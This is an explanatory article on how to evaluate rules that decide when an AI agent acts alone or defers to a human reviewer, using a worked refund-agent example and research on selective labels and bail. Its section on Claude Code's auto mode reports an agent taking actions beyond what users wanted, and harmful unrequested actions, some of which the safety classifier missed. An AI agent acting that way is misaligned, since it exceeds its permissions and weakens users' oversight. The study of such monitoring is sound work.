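# Learning when an AI agent should defer if the outcome of the other choice is never observed

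## What a deferral log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing records or moving money. The organization that runs it can let it act alone on some cases and send the rest to a person, using a deferral rule to choose between the two in each case. The rule may be a fixed policy (every payment over a set amount goes to a supervisor), a threshold on the agent's confidence, or a separate model trained for the purpose. Learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that fits such rules to data, grew out of older work on classifiers that can withhold a prediction.

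Under a good deferral rule, an agent hands a case to a human when the human would do better by enough to justify the human's time. Checking a rule against that standard means comparing what happened in each case with what would have happened under the other choice, which ordinary operation almost never reveals. If the agent acts, nobody learns how a human would have handled the case, and if a human steps in and does something else, nobody learns how the agent's action would have turned out. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it also lacks the outcome of the other choice.

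Most methods for this problem were developed for bail hearings, loan applications and medical testing, before language-model agents existed. Some put limits on what the missing outcomes could be, some use chance differences in who reviewed which cases, and some reweight the cases in the log. Others collect the missing outcomes directly, by assigning cases at random or by running the same case both ways. All of them depend on what the log records.

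### The log of a refund agent

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message and order history, then chooses an action, such as a full refund, store credit, or a denial. It either executes the action itself or passes the request to a human reviewer with the proposed action attached. The reviewer either approves the proposal unchanged or refuses it and handles the request another way. Sixty days later, the shop marks the request as having ended badly if somebody had to reverse the decision or the customer disputed it, and as having ended well otherwise.

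Suppose the log covers 10,000 requests (the numbers are invented). The agent executed 8,000, and 7,600 of those ended well. It deferred the other 2,000 to a reviewer. The reviewer approved 1,200 of the agent's proposals unchanged, and 1,080 of those requests ended well. The reviewer refused the other 800 proposals and used their own solution instead, and 720 of those requests ended well.

A row of this log can lack the outcome of the agent's action, the human's decision, or the outcome of that decision.

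| Path of the request | Requests | Ended well | Outcome of the agent's action | Human's decision | Outcome of the human's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 8,000 | 7,600 | In the log | Missing | Missing |
| Deferred, approved unchanged | 1,200 | 1,080 | In the log, if review itself changed nothing | In the log | In the log |
| Deferred, refused | 800 | 720 | Missing | In the log | In the log |

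When a request was executed without review, the outcome of deferring is unknown because the reviewer never made a decision. If the reviewer had approved the request, the shop would have done the same thing, presumably with the same result. The outcome could have differed only if the reviewer would have refused, and the log doesn't show which of the 8,000 requests the reviewer would have refused.

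Approved requests have the most nearly complete rows in the log. The shop did exactly what the agent had proposed, so the result can stand in for what would have happened without any review. This assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this assumption "single-blind". It can fail, for example when a refund that sits in a review queue for two days annoys a customer whom an instant refund would have satisfied.

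In this log, executed requests ended well 95% of the time and deferred ones 90%, but that doesn't show that deferring lowers the success rate by five points, since the agent presumably deferred harder requests. Nor does the reviewer's approval of 60% of the proposals prove that most deferrals were a waste, because 120 of the approved requests ended badly, so there were problems that the reviewer missed. A refusal doesn't prove the agent wrong either. The log would contain the same row whether the reviewer stopped a denial that would have led to a dispute or swapped a refund for store credit when the customer would have been happy with either.

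### Potential outcomes and the gain from deferring

Statisticians have a notation for this. Every request has two potential outcomes: Y(act), the result if the agent acts alone, and Y(defer), the result if the agent hands the request over, whatever the human then does with it. Let each equal 1 if the request ends well and 0 if it ends badly, and let D be 1 for a deferred case and 0 for an executed one. The outcome in the log is then

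Y = D · Y(defer) + (1 − D) · Y(act)

and the result of the choice that nobody made, the counterfactual outcome, drops out. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, set out deferral in just these terms. They also spell out an assumption behind the notation: the outcome of one case must not depend on how the system routed the others. A crowded review queue can break that too, because each extra deferral slows down the rest.

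Now let r(x) be a deferral rule that equals 1 if it defers cases with recorded features x and 0 if it lets the agent act, and let c be the cost of a review, in the same units as the outcome. The value of the rule is the average result it would produce:

V(r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · Y(act) + r(x) · (Y(defer) − c) ]

The gain from deferring a given kind of case is

τ(x) = E[ Y(defer) − Y(act) | x ] − c

and a line of algebra turns the value of the rule into

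V(r) = E[ Y(act) ] + E[ r(x) · τ(x) ].

The term E[Y(act)], how well the agent would do on average if it never deferred, is the same for every rule. So the best rule defers wherever τ(x) is above zero, and two rules differ in value only through the cases they route differently. Anyone comparing a new rule with the current one can therefore ignore the cases on which they agree. But where they disagree, the log lacks the outcome of the new rule's choice, except for approved proposals.

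Many systems estimate how likely the agent is to fail, rather than τ(x), and defer above some threshold. A threshold can't distinguish between requests with the same failure risk, even if deferring would help with only one of them. Suppose the agent would fail 30% of the time on each of two requests. In the first, a customer says a lamp arrived broken, but the photo is unreadable. A reviewer can phone the customer, and requests like this then end well 95% of the time. In the second, the goods came from an outside seller who has since gone out of business. A reviewer has no options that the agent lacks, so the request ends well 70% of the time whoever handles it. If a review carries a penalty of 0.05, the gain from deferring is 0.95 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.20 for the first request and 0.70 − 0.70 − 0.05 = −0.05 for the second.

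Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this argument for language-model agents and support it with experiments that restart an agent from a saved state. They add that better calibration doesn't solve the problem, because making a risk score's probabilities accurate changes the scale without separating the two cases. A threshold on risk can still be optimal. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that it is when the benefit of intervening rises steadily with risk, as it does if handing over always has the same payoff. For that payoff to be fixed with a human reviewer, the reviewer would have to be equally good at every task.

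### Selective labels and bandit feedback

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named one form of this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their example, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, so the judge's decision determines which cases get a label. Their method for working around the problem, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. A model trained on released defendants estimates outcomes only for defendants who are released, while its makers wanted estimates for all defendants. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write the first quantity as P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 marks the people whose outcomes the human decision allowed to be observed, and the second as P(Y | X).

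Outcomes are missing for only one of the two choices, which limits what an evaluation can check. D'Amour once worked with a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, the repayment record showed whether the borrower had defaulted as the model predicted. There was no such record when the model would have made a loan that an officer had refused, yet the company needed those cases to judge whether it could safely lend to more people.

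When a lender refuses a loan, a researcher can fill in the outcome by definition, because a loan that nobody made cannot default. This leaves only one potential outcome uncertain, whereas in the refund log both are. The reviewer's own solutions failed 80 times out of 800, which nobody could have known in advance. Data like these are an example of what machine learning calls bandit feedback, after the slot machine (the "one-armed bandit"), because a player sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the one next to it would have paid. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to teams of humans and algorithms, with medical treatment and pricing as examples. A doctor's records show how a patient responded to the treatment given, but not which treatment was correct.

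Selective labels are the extreme version, in which one choice reveals an outcome and the other reveals nothing. An agent's log can contain both this version and the milder one. If the reviewer refuses a suspicious request and the shop never finds out whether the claim was honest, the log records an outcome for the refusal, such as no dispute, but no label for the customer.

### What classical learning to defer requires

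The founding method assumes much richer data. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, considered a model that either predicts a label or passes the case to an outside decision-maker. They trained it to minimize the loss of the two together. In slightly simplified notation, that loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + sᵢ · ( ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + γ ) ]

Here yᵢ is the true label of case i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, mᵢ is the human's prediction, and ℓ is the loss for a wrong prediction. The variable sᵢ is 1 if the model defers, and γ is a penalty for each deferral. Earlier work on classifiers with a reject option gave every rejection the same fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proved that this is the special case in which the human has the same loss on every example, and they used a medical example to explain why they dropped it. A model may be poor at recognizing melanoma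 without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the method to any number of classes and found a loss that is practical to optimize and has the right minimum: with unlimited data, and no restriction on the functions it may choose, it leads to the best possible rule. If all errors cost the same, that rule is to defer whenever

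P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x),

that is, whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. This is τ(x) ≥ 0 again, with "the prediction was correct" as the outcome and no charge for the review.

The data requirement follows from the arithmetic of training. Suppose the model defers case i with probability πᵢ, which is how Madras and colleagues make the switch trainable. The expected loss on the case is (1 − πᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + πᵢ · (ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + γ), and its slope with respect to πᵢ is

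ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + γ − ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

A negative slope pushes the model toward deferring cases like this one. The slope is a one-case estimate of the gain from deferring, with the sign reversed. Computing it requires both the true label and the human's prediction for that case, so Mozannar and Sontag assume a training set of triples (x, y, m). Such triples are scarce. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decision records were hard to obtain, and several of Mozannar and Sontag's experts were also synthetic.

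The refund log falls well short of this. Only 2,000 of its 10,000 rows include a human decision. Strictly speaking, none has a true label, because the rows record whether the action taken worked out but not what the right action would have been.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) criticize the whole approach because of this mismatch. Their running example is payment fraud, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review perhaps 5% of them. Analysts hired to review the hardest cases can't also review everything needed to train a model. Mozannar and Sontag had suggested learning how the human decides from the rows that include the human's decision, then filling in the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this works only if the complete rows resemble the incomplete ones, and in practice they don't, because analysts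 get the purchases on which the model was least confident. A deferral system also can't retrain itself on the data it produces in operation, because that data lacks the human's answer for every case the system kept.

They also argue that the method cannot handle selective labels, because it needs the true outcome to grade the humans, and the shop never learns whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using rewards in place of labels. But their training data come from a period when humans made every decision, so their method still needs a human decision in every row.

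Leitão and colleagues ran no experiments, but their central point hardly needs them because it follows from the loss function. Later work has addressed the missing human predictions. The bibliography of *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists a 2025 method for handling missing expert annotations. But even if the human's answers were reconstructed perfectly, a case could not be graded if nobody knew its true label.

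### Why an action is harder to score than a prediction

If the agent only makes predictions, its developers can fill part of the gap in the log afterwards. For example, if a model flags hate speech and leaves some posts to human moderators, the developers can later run it on the deferred posts, without publishing anything, and compare its answers and the moderators' with the true labels. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, in which the model can be run freely and without side effects. On a hate-speech dataset, they found that handing every post to the human raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. When the system deferred only the tenth of posts with the highest deferral scores, the human was about 30 points more accurate on those posts than the model would have been. The usual measure, the accuracy of the whole system minus that of the model alone, multiplies this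 effect by the share of deferred cases, so it would be only about 3 points.

A developer can rerun a model on old cases, but nobody can recover what a loan officer or moderator would have decided on cases they never saw.

For actions, the shop can't recover the outcome of the other choice in either direction. It has the agent's proposals for the 800 refused requests, but it can't observe how customers would have responded to refunds they never received or denials they never read. Palomba and colleagues treat systems whose calls are costly or have side effects as a separate scenario, in which they can recover the effect of deferring only for cases near the deferral threshold.

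Some agent decisions fall in between. If the shop's policy settles whether a refund is due, an auditor can check a proposal against the policy and mark it right or wrong, which makes the proposal a prediction with a true label. This is worth doing where possible, but the shop is then measuring whether proposals follow the policy, not how they turn out. A denial can be correct under the policy and still lead to a dispute.

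Agents also act in sequences, so the outcome of a deferral depends on when it happens. A reviewer who takes over after the agent has sent a wrong refund has a worse problem than one who takes over before. Lin and colleagues point out that a deferral can save the most before the agent commits to something irreversible, and may save less from then on. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) mentions a US safety investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that counted 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A log that files those incidents under "deferred" attributes the crashes to the drivers and not to the software. For an agent, then, Y(defer) has a clear meaning only if the log also shows at which step the handover took place and what the agent had already done.

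### Overlap and hidden confounders

Two conditions largely determine how far a log can make up for its missing outcomes. Both concern the logging rule, meaning the deferral rule or human practice the shop followed while collecting the data.

The propensity is the probability that the rule gave to the choice it made. Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of case had some chance of being executed and some chance of being deferred. If the shop sends every request over $500 to a reviewer, the log contains no executed request over $500, and adding more $40 refunds does not make up for that. Choe and colleagues show that if a classifier abstains by a fixed rule, its accuracy on the abstained cases could be anything, and the data cannot narrow it down without further assumptions.

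De-Arteaga and colleagues think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption where human decisions determine the labels. Humans all decide the easiest cases the same way, so the data contain no outcomes for the other decision. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may not be eligible for bail. With agents, which cases lack outcomes can also change when the model changes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the implicit thresholds at which language models hand over a decision and found a difference of 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models of the same family. The tests covered binary predictions rather than actions, but if thresholds for refunds differ similarly, a log made under one model may contain almost no information about the cases its successor would execute.

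A hidden confounder is something that influenced both the choice and the outcome but is missing from the log. D'Amour describes "intangibles" that a loan officer notices but never records. In the refund example, suppose the reviewer can open a second system that shows earlier fraud by the same customer, and refuses the proposed refund whenever it does. In the log, the refused requests look just like the approved ones, 90% of which ended well. Anyone who concluded that the refused refunds would have ended well just as often would be badly wrong, because the reviewer picked out the bad ones using information that nobody else can see. Gao and colleagues have to assume that no such factor exists, and they concede that data alone generally cannot confirm this, so someone has to know how the reviewers work.

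A deferral log records two choices, and each tends to fail a different one of these conditions. The agent chose which requests to defer using inputs that the shop can store in full. If the shop stores them, no hidden factor drove that choice, but a fixed threshold leaves little or no overlap. The reviewer chose which proposals to refuse. Reviewers vary, so they probably approved some proposals and refused similar-looking ones, but partly for reasons that nobody wrote down.

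## What can be concluded from the log without further assumptions

Each missing outcome in the refund log can only be a success or a failure, even if nobody knows the reviewers' reasons for refusing. The shop can therefore calculate the best and worst possible totals. The resulting ranges are often wide, but they are safer than the success rates people usually take directly from such a log.

### Errors from reading the log at face value

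The agent succeeded on 95% of executed requests, but this isn't its success rate on all requests. The rate was 90% on the approved proposals and is unknown for the 800 refused ones.

Lending data suggest how large this error can get. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) examines small loans that the company Monedo made in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected, and the rate among all 1,967 was 66%.

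A lender that tests its models only on accepted applicants may also choose the wrong model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) compared credit models' rankings on accepted applicants with their rankings on an unbiased sample, using a standard measure of how well a score separates good loans from bad. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so picking the top-ranked model on accepted applicants was about as good as picking one at random.

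Suppose the shop wants to replace its reviewers with a classifier trained on their refusals. The training data would be the 2,000 deferred requests, which the agent had already found doubtful, and reviewers refused 40% of those. If the classifier also refused 40% of the 8,000 executed requests, it would refuse 3,200. But only 400 executed requests ended badly, so at least 2,800 of those refusals would block requests that had turned out fine. A classifier with informative features should do better, but testing it on more deferred requests won't show how much better.

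De-Arteaga and colleagues studied data from a child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which calls to investigate. They trained a model on the investigated calls to predict whether a child would later be placed outside the home. The model gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that workers confidently screened out, so its extrapolation looked reasonable. They then repeated the exercise with partly simulated labels, in which the workers were right to screen those calls out. This time the model did not generalize to the screened-out calls, and a test on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the failure.

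If a rule is retrained on the cases it chose to execute, its earlier versions determine which cases later versions learn from. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this for a lender over 500 rounds. In each round, a model accepted the applicants it considered safest, and the lender retrained it on the repayment outcomes of everyone accepted so far. When evaluated on past accepted applicants, the model seemed to pick loans of which 1.4% would go bad, but the figure was 21% on new applicants. The model improved as its data grew but never matched one trained on the outcomes of all applicants, and the gap averaged 6 percentage points.

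The simulated lender had recorded every feature that mattered, so hidden confounding did not cause the damage. The lender was also very selective, and Kozodoi and colleagues found that the damage shrank as the lender accepted more people. The damage should therefore be smaller for an agent that executes 80% of its requests, although the same loop can leave a rule stuck when it learns during deployment.

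### Worst-case bounds

To bound a success rate, count every missing outcome as a failure, then count every missing outcome as a success. If a share m of the outcomes is missing and the recorded ones have an average of ȳ, the overall success rate lies between

(1 − m) · ȳ and (1 − m) · ȳ + m.

The log shows 7,600 successes among executed requests and 1,080 among approved proposals, or 8,680 in total. The outcomes the agent would have had on another 800 requests are missing, so if it had acted alone on all 10,000, its success rate would have been between 86.8% (all 800 fail) and 94.8% (all 800 succeed). The same calculation for the 2,000 deferred requests gives a range of 54% to 94%, compared with the humans' actual rate of (1,080 + 720) / 2,000 = 90%.

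| Quantity | If all 800 refused proposals would have failed | If all 800 would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success on all 10,000 requests | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| Agent's success on the 2,000 deferred requests | 54% | 94% |
| Gain from deferring those 2,000, before the cost of review | +36 points | −4 points |

The 95% from the executed requests is above the possible range for all requests, so it is too high whatever would have happened to the refused proposals. Whether deferring improved outcomes remains unknown. The reviewers may have prevented hundreds of bad outcomes or done slightly worse than the agent would have alone.

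These figures still depend on one assumption from the previous section, that review doesn't change the outcome when the reviewer approves a proposal. Without it, the result the agent would have had alone is unknown for all 2,000 deferred requests, and its success rate on all requests could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

A longer log would do little to narrow the range. With 10,000 requests, the sampling error on the lower bound is about ±0.7 percentage points, and a log ten times as long would reduce it to ±0.2. The bounds would still be eight points apart, because a reviewer refused the agent's proposal on 8% of requests. Economists call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not to a single number.

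A range can still be enough to make a decision. When a reviewer approves a proposal, Y(defer) and Y(act) are equal, so only refusals can contribute to the gain from deferring. The gain is at most the share of deferred requests in which the reviewer refused the proposal and then resolved the request well (720 / 2,000 = 36%). At worst, deferring causes a loss equal to the share in which the reviewer refused and then resolved the request badly (80 / 2,000 = 4%).

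Suppose that 400 of the deferred requests concerned items under $20, and that reviewers refused only 10 of those proposals and resolved all 10 well. Deferring these requests can't have gained more than 2.5 points. If a review carries a penalty of 0.05, or 5 points, as in the earlier example of the broken lamp, the shop should let the agent handle similar requests, whatever would have happened if the 10 refused proposals had gone ahead.

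The log doesn't show how human reviewers would have handled the 8,000 executed requests, 95% of which ended well. Reviewers could have failed on all of them or succeeded on all of them, so the gain from deferring them all lies between −95 and +5 points before the burden of review is counted. The lower end is absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the reviewers. The upper end is more useful because the burden of each review is equivalent to 5 points, so deferring all of these requests could at best break even.

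### Comparing two deferral rules

The shop rarely needs the exact value of a rule. Usually it wants to know whether a new rule r′ would beat the current rule r, which depends only on the cases that they route differently:

V(r′) − V(r) = E[ (r′(x) − r(x)) · τ(x) ].

The factor r′(x) − r(x) is 1 where only the new rule defers, −1 where only the old rule defers, and 0 elsewhere. So the difference equals the average gain from deferring in the first group of cases minus the average gain from deferring in the second, with each average weighted by its group's share of all cases.

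Suppose the new rule also defers 500 requests that the agent used to execute, 400 of which ended well. If the humans had failed on all 500, the shop would have lost 400 successes, and if they had succeeded on all 500, it would have gained 100. Over 10,000 requests, the overall success rate would therefore change by between −4 and +1 percentage points. Counting each extra review as a loss of 0.05 successes lowers both ends of this range by 0.25 points.

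Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* how much precision an evaluator loses by bounding each rule's success rate separately and then subtracting the bounds. Suppose the refund agent never defers under rule A and defers only the 500 requests from the last example under rule B. Rule A's success rate lies between 86.8% and 94.8%, as before, and rule B's lies between 82.8% and 95.8%. Subtracting these ranges makes it appear that switching from A to B could change the success rate by anywhere from −12 to +9 points.

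But both rules let the agent act on the 800 requests where reviewers had refused its proposal. The unknown outcomes of those requests would be the same under both rules, so they don't affect the comparison. The subtraction counted them as failures for one rule and successes for the other. The true range is again −4 to +1.

Removing the shared uncertainty doesn't always leave a useful range. Guerdan and colleagues write that the ranges tend to be uninformative without assumptions about how the earlier decision-makers chose, and in their own example they also assumed a limit on hidden confounding. The example used a synthetic copy of about 48,000 patient records, in which physicians had used a risk score to help decide which patients to enroll in a special care program. By the direct comparison, an algorithm alone would have been right less often than the physicians when it left patients out,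 in every group examined except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges could support that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over.

A bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that bounds can sometimes settle a comparison without such a limit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so its error rate could only be bounded, and the bounds are tighter the more often it agrees with the judge. Although the two disagreed in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the bounds were tight enough to show that the algorithm alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The data were interim, and the paper presents them as an illustration of its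 method.

The same experiment also allowed an exact comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the recommendations. Nobody can count the people who received cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it. But because the cases that came with a recommendation were chosen at random, both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge released more of these people with the recommendation than without it, correspondingly fewer of them must have received cash bail. The difference in unnecessary bail between the groups is therefore identified, even though the amount in each group is not. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from the recommendations.

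### Accuracy and fairness with missing labels

An organization may also have to show that no other rule would be both more accurate and fairer than the one it uses. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study when data with missing labels are enough to show this. They measure an algorithm by its error rates for two groups of people and by the difference between the groups in how often it makes a positive decision, such as granting a loan. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

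If the earlier decision-makers could have used any information, the log gives only bounds on the error rates. The difference in decision rates is known exactly, because computing it requires no outcomes. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check one way of filling in the missing labels, in which the current algorithm is right about every unlabeled case. If another algorithm still does better for both groups and is at least as fair, the same holds however the labels are filled in. If no algorithm even weakly beats the current one under this assumption, the data can't rule out that the current one is on the frontier.

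A simplified example with one group shows why this works. Suppose the current algorithm would refuse 100 similar loan applicants. Human loan officers approved 70 of them, of whom 55 repaid and 15 defaulted, so the algorithm was wrong about 55 people. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, which is the best case for the algorithm, a rule that accepts all 100 would be wrong about only 15 + 30 = 45. If the officers had instead approved 60, with 45 repaying and 15 defaulting, the same assumption would give the new rule 15 + 40 = 55 errors and the algorithm 45. The data would then not show which rule is better, even though three quarters of the borrowers had repaid.

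The result for "unrestricted" selection applies only to outcomes with two values, and it requires some recorded outcomes of both values for every kind of case. A fixed deferral threshold violates this requirement.

Liu and colleagues get an exact frontier instead of bounds by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is recorded is unrelated to the outcome or the person's group. They also assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. Reweighting the labeled cases then identifies the whole frontier for any measure of accuracy and fairness. The first assumption holds if a known random rule decided which labels to collect. They warn that it may fail if the decision-makers used information that never reached the data, such as interviews or free text.

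Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test for the bounded case and have not yet published applications to real data. Their method also needs a label for grading either decision. The refund log has no such label unless an auditor checks the proposals against a policy.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In a newer setting, auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks potentially risky actions. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides again.

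Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a classifier on three datasets. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Those 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. When an employee refused, the action never ran, so the label "dangerous" is a judgment about what would have happened. The set excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody flagged, and users approve 93% of the requests they see. The 17% miss rate therefore applies only to overreach that somebody noticed. If another 52 dangerous actions went unnoticed, the classifier's miss rate on all 104 could be anywhere from 9% to 59%.

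Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that recorded the human's and the classifier's decisions on the same cases, which are usually not both available. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session, and partway through replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. In 800 cases only the classifier caught the danger, and in 6 cases only the human did.

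This is strong evidence that routine human approval is a weak safeguard against obviously dangerous commands. The evidence includes no outcomes because the dangerous commands never ran, and it doesn't measure how either reviewer would treat borderline requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The result of one deferral therefore depends on the others, as it does when a review queue is crowded. If a rule starts deferring twice as often, people may review every case less accurately, including the cases it already deferred.

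Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the other tests, this one covers harm from actions the agent took, although a model graded the severity. But it compares only flagged sessions, and users chose the mode themselves. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up a larger share of all auto-mode sessions than of all manual ones.

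## Using differences between reviewers and cases near the deferral threshold

The bounds on the refund log are wide because they allow for any outcome in the 800 refused proposals. Many logs can support narrower bounds because similar requests sometimes get different treatment. One request may go to a reviewer who approves nearly everything, while a similar one goes to a reviewer who refuses half. Or one request may score just below the deferral threshold and be executed by the agent, while another scores just above it and goes to a human. If it was a matter of chance which request got which treatment, the outcome of one is evidence about the missing outcome of the other.

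Differences between reviewers help with the reviewers' refusals, and cases near the threshold help with the agent's own choice to defer.

### Contraction

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a model could screen the agent's proposals better than its reviewers do. The model would give each proposal a risk score and refuse the riskiest. Whenever it would approve something a reviewer refused, the log has no outcome to check it against. *The Selective Labels Problem* gets around this with contraction, which starts from the reviewer who refused the least:

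1. Use a log in which chance decided which reviewer got which proposal, so that all reviewers saw the same mix.
2. Take the reviewer with the highest approval rate and keep only the proposals that this reviewer approved. All of them have outcomes.
3. Rank these approvals by the model's risk score and remove the riskiest until the approval rate has fallen to that of a stricter reviewer.
4. Count the failures that remain and compare them with the stricter reviewer's failures.

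If the lenient reviewer saw n proposals and approved a fraction a of them, lowering the approval rate to r means removing n · (a − r) approvals. Each reviewer's failure rate is then the failure count divided by n, the number of proposals seen.

Say reviewers A and B each get 100 randomly assigned proposals. A approves 90, of which 9 end badly. B approves 70, of which 5 end badly. To match B's approval rate, the shop removes the 20 of A's approvals that the model ranks as riskiest. If 6 of those 20 ended badly, 3 failures remain among A's other 70, compared with B's 5.

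The approval rates have to match because anyone can reduce failures by refusing more. Removing 20 of A's approvals at random would have eliminated 2 failures on average. B refused 20 more proposals than A and had 4 fewer failures, while using the model's ranking eliminated 6.

With 100 proposals per reviewer, the difference between 3 failures and 5 could easily be chance. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,500 proposals per reviewer. Pooling reviewers with similar approval rates helps, and it also avoids labeling someone "most lenient" because they happened to get an easy week. The tests in *The Selective Labels Problem* used real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

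### Why hidden confounders matter less here

Suppose both reviewers check the unlogged fraud records from the earlier example. Predicting the refused proposals' outcomes from the approved ones would then give misleading results, because the reviewers used information that isn't in the log.

Contraction counts only failures that happened, so it doesn't need to predict unobserved outcomes. Random assignment makes A's 100 proposals comparable with B's 100 in every respect, including the customers' fraud records. The hidden information can still cause the model to rank cases badly, because the model learned from a selected sample. But then more failures remain after the removal, so the bad ranking shows up in the comparison.

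However, the 10 proposals that A refused stay refused throughout, so the shop has tested only A and the model working in series. A model working alone might approve some of those 10. In the worst case it would approve all of them and all would fail, so the count could be as high as 13 instead of 3. This is plausible because A may have refused those proposals over a fraud record that the model does not have. The shop can at least count how many of A's refusals the model would have approved. If there are none, the model alone would give the same result as A and the model in series.

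Contraction also can't give an exact result for a rule that approves more than the most lenient reviewer does. To evaluate a rule that approves 95 of 100 proposals, the shop would need outcomes for 5 of the 10 that A refused. Without them, the failure count could be anywhere from 9 to 14. This limit is awkward because a shop that automates review often hopes to approve more than its reviewers do.

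Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, objects that contraction also requires a reviewer at each approval rate of interest. He instead predicts the failure rate for each kind of case from its recorded features, then adds up the predictions for the cases a rule would approve. This works at any approval rate and doesn't require random assignment. But it assumes that the recorded features include everything the judges used, and that all judges rank cases the same way and differ only in their threshold for approval. It therefore gives up the protection against hidden confounders, which was the main reason to use contraction. The simulation he describes, with 100 judges and 500 defendants each, includes no hidden factor.

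Agents raise a further problem that bail researchers can mostly ignore. A jailed defendant cannot miss a hearing, so jailing someone who would have missed one prevents that failure. But when a reviewer refuses a refund proposal, whatever happens to the customer instead can also go wrong. Suppose 10% of refused requests went wrong, which adds 1 failure to A's total and 3 to B's. B then has 8 failures. A and the model together have 4, plus any from the 20 extra refusals. The model comes out ahead only if fewer than 4 of those 20 would have gone wrong, and we can't tell from the log whether that is the case.

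Contraction fits best where refusing an action rules out the harm. For example, a blocked payment can't go to a fraudster, and a blocked command can't delete a database. If the human's alternative has its own risks, contraction leaves them out, because it compares only the failures among actions that each screen allows.

### The bail study

The best-known study to use differences between judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released could improve on judges' bail decisions. To deal with the selective labels, they relied partly on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

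In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

An algorithm could also look better than judges just because it has a narrower goal. A judge may care more about violent crime than about crime in general, or may be trying to avoid racial inequities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while racial disparities shrank. A shop would need to check for this too. If a reviewer refuses a refund because it would set an expensive precedent, the refusal counts as a mistake in a measure based on disputes.

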